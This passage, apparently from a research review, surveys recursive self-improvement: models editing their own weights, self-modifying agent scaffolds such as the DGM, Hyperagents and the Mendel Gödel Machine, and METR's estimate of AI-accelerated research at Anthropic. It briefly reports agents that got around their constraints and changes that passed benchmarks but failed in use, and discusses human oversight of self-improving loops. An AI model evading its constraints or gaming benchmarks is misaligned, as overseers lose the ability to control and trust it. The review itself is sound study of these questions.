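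In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had run out of space, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared the average hidden states of finished and unfinished answers at layer 8 and took the difference as a direction u. It then weakened by 5% what two matrices in that layer write along this direction:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀW

Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times, and its best edit gained 6.6 points. That edit was much cruder, since it raised one type of parameter by the same amount in every layer of a certain kind. It too left fewer answers unfinished.

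Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The model found the faulty matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the faulty matrix alone would have restored it to 55.0%, so the needless changes to the other 19 undid much of the repair. Among smaller models in the same family, the 2B model made no edits, and the 4B and 9B models made random changes that broke them.

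The 27B model learned about its weights largely by experiment, and reading weights alone seems to reveal much less. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a model that could read a network's weights but not run it, and concluded that the model relied on local arithmetic and prior knowledge instead of tracing how the weights work together. People also supplied some of the insight in these experiments. Fan and colleagues gave their model a ready-made function for weakening a direction, and the prompt in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a similar project, included a suggestion to compare a layer's activity on right and wrong answers.

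Direct editing can work even with almost no understanding. Ling and colleagues had Qwen3.5-0.8B propose changes to its own weights, while a fixed outer loop kept those that raised its score on practice questions. The model tended to edit whatever came first in the list of weights, and its entire explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." The best run raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%. Runs the researchers had picked in advance gained about 25 points on average.

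In one version of the experiment, random edits reached a best score of 32.8% on GSM8K, about the same as the 31.9% reached by the model's own edits. On the harder MATH500, random edits produced no improvement with the same number of tries, while the model's edits reached 17.3%. The model's proposals were therefore sometimes better than chance, but most of the improvement came from the outer loop, much as it comes from testing in the DGM.

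### Changing weights and scaffold together

Weights and scaffold depend on each other, since a model trained with one set of tools may do badly with another. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) propose a cycle for improving both. The system builds many scaffolds for a model, trains the model on the results of using them, and then rebuilds the scaffolds for the updated model. HELIX assembles the scaffolds from parts of four open-source agents and records which parts each run used.

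So far, Fan and Huang have tested only the scaffold stage. They tried 65 scaffolds around a frozen model, running each once on the same 100 programming tasks. The starting scaffold solved 50 tasks and the best one solved 52, a difference that could easily be luck. But the scaffolds succeeded on different tasks, and together they solved 79 of the 100. Fan and Huang then used 200 runs from a follow-up test to produce 438 training records, including 154 pairs of better and worse solutions, but they have not yet trained a model on these records.

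*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does change both the weights and the scaffold. It alternates between fine-tuning a small Qwen model on its own successful attempts and searching for a better scaffold. On competition mathematics, scaffold search alone reached 0.4%, training alone 15.4% and alternating between them 24.8%. Finishing all the training before starting the scaffold search gave only 15.6%. The untrained model ran out of space on nearly every answer, which no scaffold could fix, but after a little training the scaffold changes began to help. Kim and colleagues picked the best version of each system by its score on the test problems, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

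WHALE follows a fixed program, whereas in Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues' *SIA* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides when to rewrite the scaffold, when to train the model, and which training algorithm to use. On a test of classifying Chinese criminal cases, scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training then raised it to 70.1%. But the agent trains a different model, gpt-oss-120b, so the training does not improve the agent itself.

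## Is this recursive self-improvement? The disagreement and the evidence

The systems described so far all make improvements, but people still supply the model, the tests or the outer loop. Researchers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is possible under those conditions, and about how much the opacity of the model's weights hinders it.

### What researchers claim

Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without anyone proving that a change would help or working out what each gene did. The designers of the DGM think AI can improve in the same way. Sakana AI, which helped build the DGM, makes this comparison in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, where it announces a Tokyo laboratory for recursive self-improvement. The company plans a cycle in which better models make a better automated researcher, which builds better models. It expects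 this to work with modest computing power, and points out that its ShinkaEvolve system solved hard optimisation problems after trying only 150 candidate programs. It also cites a 2024 project in which a language model wrote a new algorithm for training language models.

These are separate pieces of the cycle, and Sakana AI places the closed loop at a later stage of its plan. It also admits that some loops drifted away from the problems they were meant for, some changes passed benchmarks but failed in use, and some agents got around their constraints.

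Two surveys from 2026 apply a stricter standard. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated optimization alone is not recursive improvement. They say existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but no study has shown reliable acceleration. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb but depended on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. Today's systems use a benchmark for much of that filtering, and people choose the benchmark. Still, Ren and colleagues' formal definition of self-improvement is fairly loose, covering any update that a system makes to its own model or scaffold.

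One could also argue that a system can't improve itself quickly unless it understands its weights. No prominent researcher seems to defend this outright. Ren and colleagues come closest. They say that having to search through raw weights or low-level code held earlier systems back, but they think language models have eased the problem because a model can describe a change in words and make it in readable code. If so, not understanding the weights is mainly a problem for systems that edit them directly.

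### Do better agents make better improvements?

The DGM did better when improved agents made the edits than when the first agent made them all. But the later agents were also editing better code, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better editing. A fairer test would have an early agent and a late agent each modify copies of the same starting agent, with the same tasks and budget, and compare the gains. The two agents making the edits would stay fixed throughout.

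Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including itself. Unlike the DGM, it has no fixed step for turning logs into proposals. The researchers developed hyperagents for 100 iterations on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept AI papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

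Here the measure was imp@50, the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best one produced in 50 iterations. The researchers also swapped the two parts of the hyperagent separately. These are medians over five runs, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0 (0 to 13) |
| Initial | From the earlier jobs | 10 (0 to 56) |
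| From the earlier jobs | Initial | 62 (55 to 66) |
| From the earlier jobs | From the earlier jobs | 63 (54 to 63) |

Starting from the same task agent, the later meta agent gained 62 points, while the initial one gained nothing. The researchers also adapted the DGM by hand to the two earlier tasks, then moved its agents to grading, where they also gained nothing.

The later meta agents had begun recording scores across generations and keeping notes for future edits. In one note, an agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was less accurate but better balanced, and suggested combining them.

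The 62 points overstate the difference, though. The initial task agent scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. Zhang and colleagues also started from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. After 200 iterations with a meta agent from the earlier jobs, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

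The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let hyperagents keep changing their meta agents for 200 iterations, the hyperagents from the earlier jobs reached 64.0% at grading and the ones that started from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that could be chance. Having already learned something about improving gave the first group a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it let them go further. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

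On the two original jobs, the self-editing meta agent mainly replaced the adaptation that people had done by hand for the DGM. Hyperagents scored 71.0% at judging papers, against 59.0% for the hand-adapted DGM, and 0.372 against 0.348 on the robot task, but neither difference was statistically significant. With the meta agent frozen in its initial form, hyperagents scored 0% and 0.213. On Polyglot, where the DGM already worked well, hyperagents did about as well.

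The choice of which agent to develop further raises a related problem. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) in 2025, found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The HGM therefore judges an agent by its whole family. As Liu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), it adds up the successes s and failures f of the agent and all its descendants, then draws a random number from a distribution with this mean:

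(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The agent with the highest draw gets the next child. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and each of its three children solves 20, while agent B solves 24 and each of its three children solves 33. A scores higher than B on its own, but the average across parent and children is about 38% for A's family and 51% for B's, so the HGM will usually develop B.

Darzi and colleagues compared the HGM's rule with one that picks parents by their own scores. On held-out Polyglot tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the HGM's rule reached 64.0% and the simpler rule reached 60.4%. The two methods divided their testing budget differently, so the family scores may not explain the whole gap. A family score also isn't a fair test of an improver, because a child can do well by inheriting good code from a parent that is bad at editing.

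### Does the frozen model set the ceiling?

A frozen model can often do far more with a better scaffold than with a simple one. Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. Their Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) builds on the HGM but gives the agent more evidence for each edit. Besides a single failed attempt, the MGM can show the agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

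The extra evidence narrows down the cause of a failure. Suppose a task depends on five features of the scaffold, and one of them is broken. After one failure, a blind guess at the cause has a one in five chance of being right. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those features with the first, the chance rises to one in two.

Other experiments suggest the choice of model usually matters more than the scaffold. With the simple scaffold that Darzi and colleagues started from, GPT-4o solved 22.0% of held-out Polyglot tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about a year later, solved 57.4%. Their search for a better scaffold raised GPT-4o's score to 28.4%, which was 29 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with the simple scaffold.

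The MGM's gain of more than 42 points is hard to compare with these because the starting scaffolds were different and Darzi and colleagues scored their agents on tasks that the search had not used. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that the HGM draws its search tasks from the full benchmark. If the MGM does the same, some of its 93.3% may come from practice on the test. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the MGM reached 78.3%, while the HGM, using a different model, reached 56.7%.

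The scaffold developed with Qwen also works well with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot with it. This is evidence that the scaffold improvements are reusable. But with scores this high, Polyglot can no longer measure much difference between models, or the limit of what a frozen model can do on harder tasks.

Newer models can also improve the search itself. Fu and colleagues, at MIT and Sakana AI, built a system called SIFT that starts from the DGM's first agent and avoids testing every child in full. A judge model reads the code of two agents and picks the one that looks better. SIFT then gives each agent a strength θ that fits all the judge's choices as well as possible, using this rule:

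P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with strength 3, for example, should beat one with strength 1 about 75% of the time. A comparison costs about 4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. After 30 steps, at a cost of about $150, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1% on the full benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the DGM after 80 steps. Three more SIFT runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%.

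Fu and colleagues kept o3-mini for solving the exercises but used GPT-5 mini to edit the agents and GPT-5.4 to judge them. Both GPT models are newer than the models in the original DGM, so some of the improvement may come from them instead of from the search method. People designed that method, as well as the HGM and the MGM, so the advance from one system to the next was not itself self-improvement.

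In these experiments, only people could replace the frozen model with a better one.

### AI that helps to build its successor

A system can train its own model, as SEAL does, but SEAL's gains soon levelled off and its updates weakened what it had learned before. AI companies instead use their current models to write code, prepare data and run experiments for the next ones.

Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, and others only for AI that does so entirely on its own. By the broader definition, it has been happening for years, since people already use each generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out. At Anthropic, which makes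 Claude, Claude now leads 26% of the research and development on new models. By this the company means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much this speeds up progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from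 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

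Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate which evidence it had to leave out. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its own researchers remained quite uncertain after seeing it. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

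Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a simple model of this, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute alone makes progress about 1.37 times as fast. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The dispute is partly about how to assign credit, because by Tadepalli's own account AI is the reason to buy the extra compute. But it also matters for future progress, because a company can't add compute as easily as it can run more copies of a model.

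In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the AI laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, and reports that this has contributed to a faster launch schedule.

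This is weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's measurements over time. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without progress speeding up, for instance if further progress is also getting harder. A company can also release models more often while improving each one by less.

Building a successor, like ordinary training, doesn't require anyone to understand a model's weights. But it probably takes more compute without that understanding, because nobody can tell from the weights whether an idea will work, so someone has to run experiments to find out. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much research labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Better understanding of the weights might reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody has measured by how much.

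People also matter to this loop because they choose the goals, judge ambiguous results and decide whether to train the next model, so they can change its direction or stop it. A system that rewrote itself would continue unless someone intervened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar gap in ordinary research between carrying out a task someone else has specified and deciding which problems are worth working on.

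Some people think this difference will soon matter little. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the reporters that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR found no clear bottleneck and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

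This argument depends heavily on how much of the research people still do, because that share limits the overall speedup. Suppose AI does a share p of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, which is 1.35 times if p is 26%, 10 times if it is 90%, and 100 times if it is 99%. This calculation leaves out that AI also helps with the work people lead, and that experiments take time whoever designs them. But if the last tasks that need people, such as choosing what to work on, are also the hardest to automate, the self-improvement loop could stay near human speed for much longer than one would expect from the share of work automated.
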